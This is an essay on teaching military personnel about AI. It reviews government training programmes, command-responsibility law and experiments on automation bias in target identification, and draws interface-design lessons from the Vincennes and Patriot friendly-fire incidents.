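Many governments have promised to train people for this work. In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Under one clause, states should ensure that personnel who use military AI or approve its use "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", so that they can judge the systems in context and guard against automation bias. By November 1 of that year 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

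The clause's main strength is that it covers commanders as well as operators. But the declaration is not legally binding, does not define "sufficiently" and does not require a test. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a blueprint from a series of international summits, goes further, calling for relevant personnel to be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what AI produces. It is odd to ask for trust in advance, because someone who understands an output may have good reason to distrust it.

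The Pentagon had a detailed plan, the *DoD AI Education Strategy* of September 2020, before either document. Congress had asked it to educate service members in relevant jobs, but the strategy covered everyone, including civilians, and divided them into six types of learner. Senior leaders would "Lead AI", product managers would "Drive AI", researchers and engineers would "Create AI", and technicians would "Embed AI" in working systems. People who explained users' needs to developers would "Facilitate AI". Everyone else who used the tools, from pilots and infantry to analysts and medics, would "Employ AI". This group, by far the largest, would learn basic concepts, how to interpret outputs and "how to identify questionable outputs".

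However, the strategy's first aim was to deliver AI faster, so it gave priority to senior leaders and product teams. Users would learn about each application when they received it. That makes sense, because people forget a course about a tool they don't have, but it delayed users' training. The first pilot taught 84 specialists in procurement and requirements.

The office behind the strategy, the Joint AI Center, closed in 2022, and the Chief Digital and AI Office took over its work. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the new office lost its direct line to the deputy secretary of defense in August 2025. The report also describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which stressed speed and said that "Responsible AI" meant using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO recommended that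 the office address its shortage of responsible AI staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the team had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave its whole workforce access to chatbots through a platform called GenAI.mil. On launch day in December 2025, a pop-up on work computers read "I want YOU to use AI". Fortune (2026) reports that a senior army official and their office wondered whether hackers had sent it. The department says more than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months. Hegseth told them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", as the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports. The department offers free training designed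 to "build confidence in using AI". Confidence helps people who avoid a useful tool, but people who already rely too much on a chatbot need to learn to trust it less.

The Marine Corps is requiring every Marine to complete 45 minutes of online training on AI concepts, practical uses and responsible use by December 31, 2026, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026). The course is meant to build awareness rather than technical skill, and the Corps was developing intermediate and advanced courses. The training mainly aims to familiarise Marines with chatbots, although authorised Marines at every level have also been able to get Maven accounts since October.

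The US Army's staff college went much deeper with a 48-hour elective. Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, reports that 130 students took it, nearly two thirds of them with little or no experience using AI in operations. They learned how language models process text, and each built an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks, for their next unit. An instructor compared AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so they know what to do when it malfunctions. But an AI error is harder to notice than a jammed rifle, because a wrong label looks just like a right one. The instructors say that all the students met the course's objectives, but Hauck gives no test results.

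West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, starts teaching AI earlier. Its *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI105, a course in computing, cyberspace and AI that all first-year cadets take, beginning with the class of 2029. About 1,200 cadets take it each year, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Spring Newsletter 2026* (2026). Those who continue can learn to check data and build models. The academy's description does not include an evaluation of the courses, though researchers have run an experiment at West Point on how people respond to machine advice.

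Similar calls have come from outside the United States. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) argues that armed forces must adapt the education of decision-makers at every level of command. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) wrote *The JAPCC AI Handbook* for commanders and staff in NATO and partner countries. JAPCC is the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked body in Germany. The handbook uses no mathematics and follows a system from the choice of problem through data, training and evaluation to monitoring in use. It is meant to help commanders question suppliers and demand results that matter in operations. A handbook can provide that help, but other evidence is needed to tell whether readers have understood it.

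Japan's first military AI policy, the Ministry of Defense's *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (July 2024), limits AI to supporting human judgement, requires human involvement, and lists target detection and identification among seven priority areas. It also calls for more AI and data specialists. The ministry's programme for outside advice and staff education had a budget of 118 million yen (roughly $800,000) in fiscal 2025, according to its *ＡＩ導入推進*. In 2023 the ministry measured the output of its AI course by attendance, according to its *AI導入推進に関する経費*. By 2025 it was asking reviewers whether its indicators were the right ones.

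Attending a course and building an AI agent don't show whether an officer would notice a wrong target. A test with planted errors, given before and after the course, would show whether officers had become better at noticing them.

American requirements are still taking shape. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* gave the Pentagon a year to add AI to its compulsory cybersecurity training, and in November 2026 *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for specialists. Learning to protect data from a chatbot is useful, but it doesn't prepare anyone to judge a target. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that in December, more than six years after the Pentagon published its plan for the six types of learner, a Pentagon board for intelligence training was working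 on requirements that a senior official called "very basic".

### When a commander should have known

Ignorance of a system's limits may also have legal consequences. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict commanders for their subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies this doctrine to military commanders who knew or "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes.

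Suppose the officers in a strike cell know that most of the vehicles an AI system marks as targets in a farming district are not targets, and they attack every marked vehicle anyway. That could be a war crime. If their commander says that nobody explained what "precision" meant (the share of marked vehicles that are real targets), judges could ask whether the test report was at headquarters and whether reports of dead farmers had been coming in for weeks.

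Courts have disagreed about how hard a commander must try to find out about subordinates' crimes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose statute used the words "had reason to know", held in the Čelebići case that commanders are liable only if they had access to information that should have warned them, and not merely for failing to look for it. In 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba read "should have known" as a more active duty to stay informed. A commander who never asked for a test report would be at greater risk of liability under the second reading.

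The doctrine of command responsibility does not cover every bad strike. A detector is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the officers made an honest mistake, there is usually no crime for their commander to answer for. But the duty of precaution still applies, and reading an available test report is a feasible check. National military law can also punish neglect of duty that falls short of a war crime.

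A commander who has attended a course on false alarms will find it hard to plead ignorance of them later, because the training can be used as evidence of what the commander knew. Some commanders might therefore prefer to avoid such training, which is a good reason to make it compulsory.

### Does literacy last, and who gets the blame?

Courses on AI go out of date quickly. Hillner's guide has an appendix on NIPRGPT, a military chatbot that the Marine Corps began to retire about a month after GenAI.mil appeared. The NATO-linked handbook of March 2026 describes military AI as overwhelmingly task-specific, although Maven's users already had language models that could help with many tasks. Probasco and colleagues admit that technical progress would soon make a detailed analysis of current systems irrelevant, so they give commanders general questions about a system's scope, its data and how people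 work with it.

The arithmetic of rare targets does not go out of date in the same way. Suppose a much better detector marks only 0.1 percent of harmless vehicles by mistake and still finds 90 percent of launchers. In the farm district, its precision would be about 90 percent. Suppose the army then used it to search a whole province with 20 launchers among 200,000 vehicles. It would mark 18 launchers and about 200 harmless vehicles, so its precision would fall to 8 percent.

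Armies could teach such principles once and give a short briefing on each new version of the software. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a RAND report that proposes certificates for Air Force personnel to collect over time. Such certificates might suit this approach.

Literacy could also become a way to blame users. After a bad strike, an army could point to the 45-minute course and say that the operator had been warned, which would make it easier to use the operator as a moral crumple zone. The Political Declaration also asks states to test systems throughout their lives and to document them so that defence staff can audit them, so it doesn't put the whole burden on users. A state that carried out only the training clause would make users responsible without giving them the facts they need.

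An operator may know that 99 of the 117 marks are wrong and still have only 86 seconds for each. In that case, training has made the operator answerable for more without providing the time to act on what they know. The commander who sets the staffing and the pace can change that, so it would be fairer to train and examine commanders first. Operators would also need access to the test results and a right to refuse without harming their careers.

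The hardest objection to answer is that no course makes an opaque model predictable. Even the engineers often cannot explain why a large neural network marked a particular truck. Gallitelli lists opacity among AI's limits, along with overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

People can use something responsibly without being able to explain each result. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often they help and how often they harm. But patients don't try to make a drug fail, and an enemy who learns which features an AI system uses to detect trucks will change how its trucks look. The error rates measured in testing may stop applying within days. A trained commander can't predict what the system will do next, but can recognise that the test results no longer hold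 and tell the unit to stop relying on the system.

Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfectly transparent model. Probasco and colleagues compare it to flipping a coin, where thousands of flips reveal the odds but not the next result. An enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way. They are also wary of language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to drones. Testers can measure how often a detector mistakes trailers for launchers, but an assistant that will attempt almost any task may not have been tested on the one an officer gives it. In that case, even a well-trained officer can know only that its error rate on that task has not been measured.

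## Do people trust machine advice too much, and does knowledge help?

Advocates of AI literacy expect people who understand a system to rely on it at the right times. Researchers can test this by giving people a task with known answers, offering them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording when they take it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential early experiment of this kind in 1999. Participants monitored a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without one. The group without the aid did better. People with the aid made errors of omission, missing events it had not pointed out, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them. In target recognition, the equivalents are overlooking a launcher that the software left unmarked and approving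 a box round an obvious grain trailer.

### A little knowledge

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024) studied how reliance on advice varies with what people know about AI. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used details such as wing and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, they received a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the adviser or its training.

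Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much they had heard about AI. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, the estimates rise more sharply, from 19 to 29 percent, then fall to 22.

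Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people with a little experience think they understand it before they have seen how it fails, and people with more experience have learned when to check its advice. Psychologists call this overconfidence among beginners the Dunning-Kruger effect.

These percentages count changed answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who never changed an answer would seem free of automation bias but would also be ignoring good advice, so the fall to 16 percent could reflect either expertise or stubbornness. An analysis in the appendix offers some evidence that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

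The study compared different people at one time, and those who knew a lot about AI may also have been more attentive or better at visual puzzles. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the top end of the curve is based on a small group.

This curve is a problem for short courses meant for everyone, because a 45-minute introduction might take someone who has never used AI from wariness to overconfidence. We can't tell whether it would, because the survey didn't follow the same people as they learned. A short course could also focus on how systems fail, and learning that is different from having heard about AI in the news.

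Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. An analyst who is good at recognising launchers may therefore resist bad advice without knowing much about AI.

### An adviser that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a task that left people very unsure of themselves. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight grey pictures of places, each for about two thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether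 to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot's opinions were random. It introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it was only guessing.

| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
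| Decisions on firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, when the robot disagreed with participants, their final answers were less accurate than coin tosses. The robot's advice was random, so it was as likely to contradict a right answer as a wrong one. Since people's first answers were right 65 percent of the time, the robot was wrong in about 65 percent of its disagreements. Always ignoring it in those cases would have kept accuracy at 65 percent, while always obeying it would have reduced accuracy to 35 percent.

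People deferred mainly when they were unsure. In the online experiment, participants who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for those who deferred to the robot. Participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Its appearance had little effect. A life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than one on a screen, and a talking humanoid influenced them only slightly more than a plain machine that displayed text.

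Whether this counts as trusting too much depends on what the participants could have known. The robot deserved no trust, but the participants couldn't discover this because nobody told them how they were doing. It is reasonable to change your answer if you are unsure of your memory and believe your partner is good at the task. The result shows the risk of giving people advice without any information on how accurate it is. It is weaker evidence about trained analysts, because the participants were university students and people recruited online, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the memory task to resemble real target identification.

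They also had no human adviser for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the deference was specific to machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. They then faced a fictional war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

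This dilemma has no agreed right answer, so it cannot reveal errors. No group reconsidered it without advice, so some cadets may also have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice. But the two advisers had almost the same influence, and in the aircraft survey people changed their answers most often on the advice of a well-tested human analyst. At least part of the apparent trust in machines may be an ordinary willingness to listen to a partner. If so, armies should also worry about bad advice from people.

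### Soldiers who ignored the machine

Trainee officers in Australia behaved quite differently. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an experiment that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in August and September 2024 with 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one set, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, someone walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

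Some clips had labels on the objects, like those that recognition software produces. The labels were right in some clips and wrong in others. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

That meant the trainees resisted wrong labels, but they also got no measurable benefit from right ones, even though some of them needed the help. In the sharper version of the cabin clips, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. A trainee who took a correct label seriously would have had a reason to hold fire, so trusting a machine too little can also kill civilians.

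Dobos and colleagues suggest that the labels had so little effect because the trainees had been warned that the labels could be wrong, and because people tend to prefer what they can see for themselves. The experiment had only 81 trainees, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

Experienced soldiers can be wary of software as well. The largest military study of this is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software,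 especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It also reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This casts serious doubt on the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated it so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence. But a preference for human sources is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable, and officers who know how their colleagues work may have good reasons for it. A comparison between the two sources would also fail to detect officers who approve too readily regardless of the source. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

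The Australian trainees and Holbrook's participants may have differed partly because the trainees could see more for themselves. The trainees had the stranger in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. An analyst watching live drone footage is in a position more like the trainees'. A commander reading a software-written summary has much less independent evidence and might defer more. The Israeli results suggest that high stakes can reduce this deference, at least when someone is considering a few strikes in an experiment.

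None of this settles the sceptics' worry about volume, because the aircraft, drone and shooting experiments asked for only ten or twelve decisions each.

### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States will draw future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an experiment in which different groups read about different uses of AI and rated their trust and support from one to five. A comparison group read a description that did not say who made the decisions or who oversaw them.

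Officers put the least trust in AI that makes strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust in it was 18.8 percent below the comparison group's, compared with 10.5 percent below when humans oversaw the AI's strategic work. Officers supported AI that directs fighting on the battlefield under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suspects that they feel obliged to accept weapons they doubt because their services plan to fight this way. Officers with more education trusted AI less.

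In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) looked more closely at what raises trust. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems. Their features, such as purpose, precision, the number of civilians killed and who regulated them, were combined at random so that the effect of each could be estimated separately. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers also trusted systems more if they gathered intelligence rather than carried out strikes, if they left humans some control, or if they came under international regulation.

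It is encouraging that officers say they trust accurate systems more, but in Lushenko's surveys, officers only rated descriptions. They did not have to decide whether to accept a recommendation or find an error. An officer who tells a researcher that AI is unreliable may still approve its targets when tired or under orders. The gap between trust and support shows that officers can support the use of systems they doubt. The finding on education has the same limit, since less trust is an improvement only if officers had too much to begin with.

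### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the most direct test of whether military education helps. In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main analysis used only the easier pictures with an AI adviser, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

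| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept the first answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they cover only the trials in which the AI gave wrong advice. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all trials, including those with right advice, where this error was impossible. The advice was wrong about half the time, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates, to 8 percent for cadets (20 errors in about 258 trials) and 18 percent for the public (143 in about 796). The adjusted figures come from a statistical model of 870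 of these trials, after excluding incomplete records. The model also allowed for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this seems to have changed the figures very little.

The 44.4 and 45.1 percent figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues present them as cases in which the AI was right, contradicted the participant, and failed to persuade them, and conclude that cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as anyone else. But the number of trials doesn't fit their description of the cases. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier pictures, and an AI advised on about four in nine of them, or about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

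If so, a cadet who recognised the aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. The rates would be poor evidence of aversion in either group. They could also hide a difference between the groups, because correct advice will more often match the answers of people who are better at the task. Kahn and colleagues warn that keeping an answer may show confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

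Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was said to be thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was said to be still in training (4.6 percent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The young members of the public showed no clear difference in their responses to tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is a good habit if they are honest. But in the experiment, the adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check, and a supplier's exaggerated claim might have had the same effect.

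### Was it the training?

The cadets did better, but it is unclear why. They were not assigned to West Point at random; the academy selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in their careers. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for only a few bonus points, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. Either the cadets were better at recognising aircraft or they tried harder, and both would help them resist wrong advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is a crude measure of skill and effort.

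Another problem is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had spread and many people had seen them make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings takes no knowledge of technology, so people's ability to do the task would not have changed. That is true, but their willingness to doubt an AI might have changed. Repeating the survey with young members of the public today would be a cheap way to find out.

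AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is the most awkward result for the case for AI literacy. Cadets scored much higher on it than the public, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from zero to one. But once the model controlled for group, people who knew more about AI did not make significantly fewer errors. This doesn't prove that knowledge is useless. The model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey, and familiarity with translation apps and film recommendations is a weak substitute for knowing how a targeting system fails. Still, the questions about AI did not capture whatever protected the cadets.

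West Point's compulsory first-year AI course cannot be the explanation either, because it began after the experiment. The cadets had encountered AI elsewhere in their education, and the academy's theme for that academic year was "The Human and the Machine", but they also had years of military training in making decisions. Any of these might have helped.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission. Participants always gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they could not miss something because the AI had not flagged it. In a real targeting cell, the software has usually marked the picture before the analyst sees it.

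The evidence that AI literacy helps is encouraging but indirect. The West Point result is a good reason to doubt that automation bias is inevitable, because one group of future officers clearly resisted wrong advice better than other young people. But it gives little reason to expect much from any particular AI course, because skill at the underlying task is a serious rival explanation. If skill protects people, an army might gain more from having analysts practise reading drone footage without software than from teaching them about machine learning.

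The results may not carry over to language models either. In the aircraft survey, the AI only labelled each aircraft friendly or hostile. A language model can also produce arguments for a wrong answer, and people who easily reject a one-word label may find those arguments much harder to reject.

### A trial that could settle it

A convincing trial would randomly assign analysts who already do this work to four kinds of training. One group would get only the usual briefing on the software. A second would take a general AI course, and a third would study the errors this system made in testing. A fourth would spend the same number of hours identifying targets without any software, which would separate knowledge of AI from skill at the task.

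The analysts would then work through a long queue of recorded cases whose correct answers the researchers knew. Most of the software's recommendations would be right. Some would be false alarms, and some pictures would contain launchers that the software had missed, so the trial could measure errors of omission as well as commission. For a sample of cases, analysts would record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. This would show when the recommendation differed from their judgement, which is unclear from the West Point figures. Analysts would see the remaining cases with the boxes already drawn, as they do at work.

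The experiment would need only about 320 analysts, with 80 in each of four groups. If each analyst met 20 wrong recommendations, and each person's answers were only modestly alike, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 18 to 12 percent in the share accepted after training. If the software was wrong 5 percent of the time, each analyst would have to review 400 recommendations, which would take nearly ten hours at 86 seconds each. Testing people for that long would also show whether they became less careful as the day went on. Giving some analysts much more time per target would show whether training helps those who have to hurry.

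Researchers would need to count both the wrong recommendations that analysts accept and the right ones they reject. Suppose a course halved the share of wrong recommendations accepted, from 20 to 10 percent, but doubled the share of right ones rejected, from 20 to 40 percent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right, the analysts would approve 5 fewer wrong targets and reject 190 more right ones. The course would have made them more suspicious but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. It might still be worthwhile if a rejected target only went to a colleague for a second look, but not if each rejection let a rocket launcher escape.

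The researchers should test everyone again six months later, after a software update that changed the system's typical errors. People who had memorised a list of faults would probably do badly, while those who had learned how to look for faults should do better. If the group that had studied the system's errors accepted fewer wrong targets than the group that had practised without software, and rejected no more right ones, that would be strong evidence that AI literacy helps. If the two groups did equally well, armies could choose practice without software, which would also prepare analysts to work when the software fails.

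## Can the design of the interface protect judgement?

Armies can change the interface as well as train its users, and a software update reaches every user at once. Bad interfaces do cause mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Hawaii once sent out a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, largely because the options in a drop-down menu were hard to tell apart. It is harder to show that a well-designed interface prevents mistakes.

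### What a screen does to a decision

Software influences a reviewer's decision by marking only some barns and by ranking the ones it marks. The reviewer checks the top of the list while still fresh and may never reach the bottom. A red symbol looks equally certain whether the score behind it is 0.99 or 0.60. The designer has to decide whether to show that score as a number, a word or a paler shade of red, or to leave it out.

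The default also determines what a weapon does when its crew is distracted. In automatic mode, the Patriot air defence system fires unless its crew stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for the crew to order the shot. The number of steps each choice takes also affects the decision. In the Pentagon's demonstration of Maven, three clicks put a detection into the workflow that ended with a strike. If refusing a target takes more work than approving it, such as a written reason and a phone call, a tired reviewer has an incentive to approve it.

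### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The cruiser shot the airliner down with missiles about seven minutes after detecting it on radar. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes. American officers ran the investigation and did not have the airliner's flight recorders, but their finding that the tapes contradicted the ship's crew is credible because it went against their own side.

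The trouble began with the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends out a coded radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers. An operator selected the new aircraft, and its symbol moved across the screen towards the ship. But the IFF device was still set to receive replies from around the airfield, because the operator had to move that setting by hand. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The reply matched a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, so the operator announced an F-14, and someone added that label to the large screen that the captain and senior officers shared. The label stayed there even though the device never received that reply again.

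A large display also showed the airliner's route as a single line, slightly out of place, although the air corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The airliner was well inside the corridor, about 3.4 miles from its centre. The captain had seen other airliners keep to the centreline and took this aircraft's distance from it as evidence that it was not an airliner.

The large screen couldn't show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, an operator reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The data showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the console readout directly in front of him. The captain was watching the gunboats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had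 tilted the ship. He had less than four minutes from first hearing about the aircraft, and less than one for the final decision.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort information that doesn't fit. The inquiry also offered a simpler explanation, that the operator may have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the airliner approached. Clearer labels on the readout might prevent that mistake, but they would be less help to someone already convinced that an F-14 was attacking. The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the inquiry traced in one case to a reading 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling.

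The inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have settled the question, but General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the false altitude report might have been pivotal. The officer who passed on the false figure already had the correct one in front of them. Putting it on the large screen would have made it easier to notice but couldn't have guaranteed that anyone looked.

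Later accounts have drawn opposite lessons from the case. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, attributes the disaster partly to the crew trusting the ship's Aegis system too much and failing to challenge its identification. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. The inquiry supports neither version. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and people decided that this one was an F-14. If the crew had trusted Aegis completely, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing, but not that it was an airliner.

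### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake and accepted a computer's wrong answer. A Patriot battery's computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. On March 22, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's. A US Navy F/A-18 pilot also died after a Patriot system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

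The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's IFF had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had probably lost power while appearing to the crew to work normally, so the cockpit had also failed to show a fault. The British investigators also named Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and the crews' training as factors.

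The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war in Iraq. Its procedures were largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, as in the farm district, real targets were rare. Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. American batteries fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes amount to about 0.005 percent of friendly flights, but 18 percent of the batteries' engagements.

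Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, so the automatic mode was not solely to blame. Puscas describes operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with displays that were confusing and sometimes wrong. Whether the crew had to confirm or veto, they had a label from the computer and very little time to question it.

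Their training had not prepared them to question it either. The army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an Army Research Laboratory review, Hawley adds that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but that the information never reached the crews' training or procedures. Investigators criticised "rote drills" and a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

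Hawley puts little of the blame on the operators, who did what the army had taught them. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. It also wanted exercises that put crews in confusing situations without warning.

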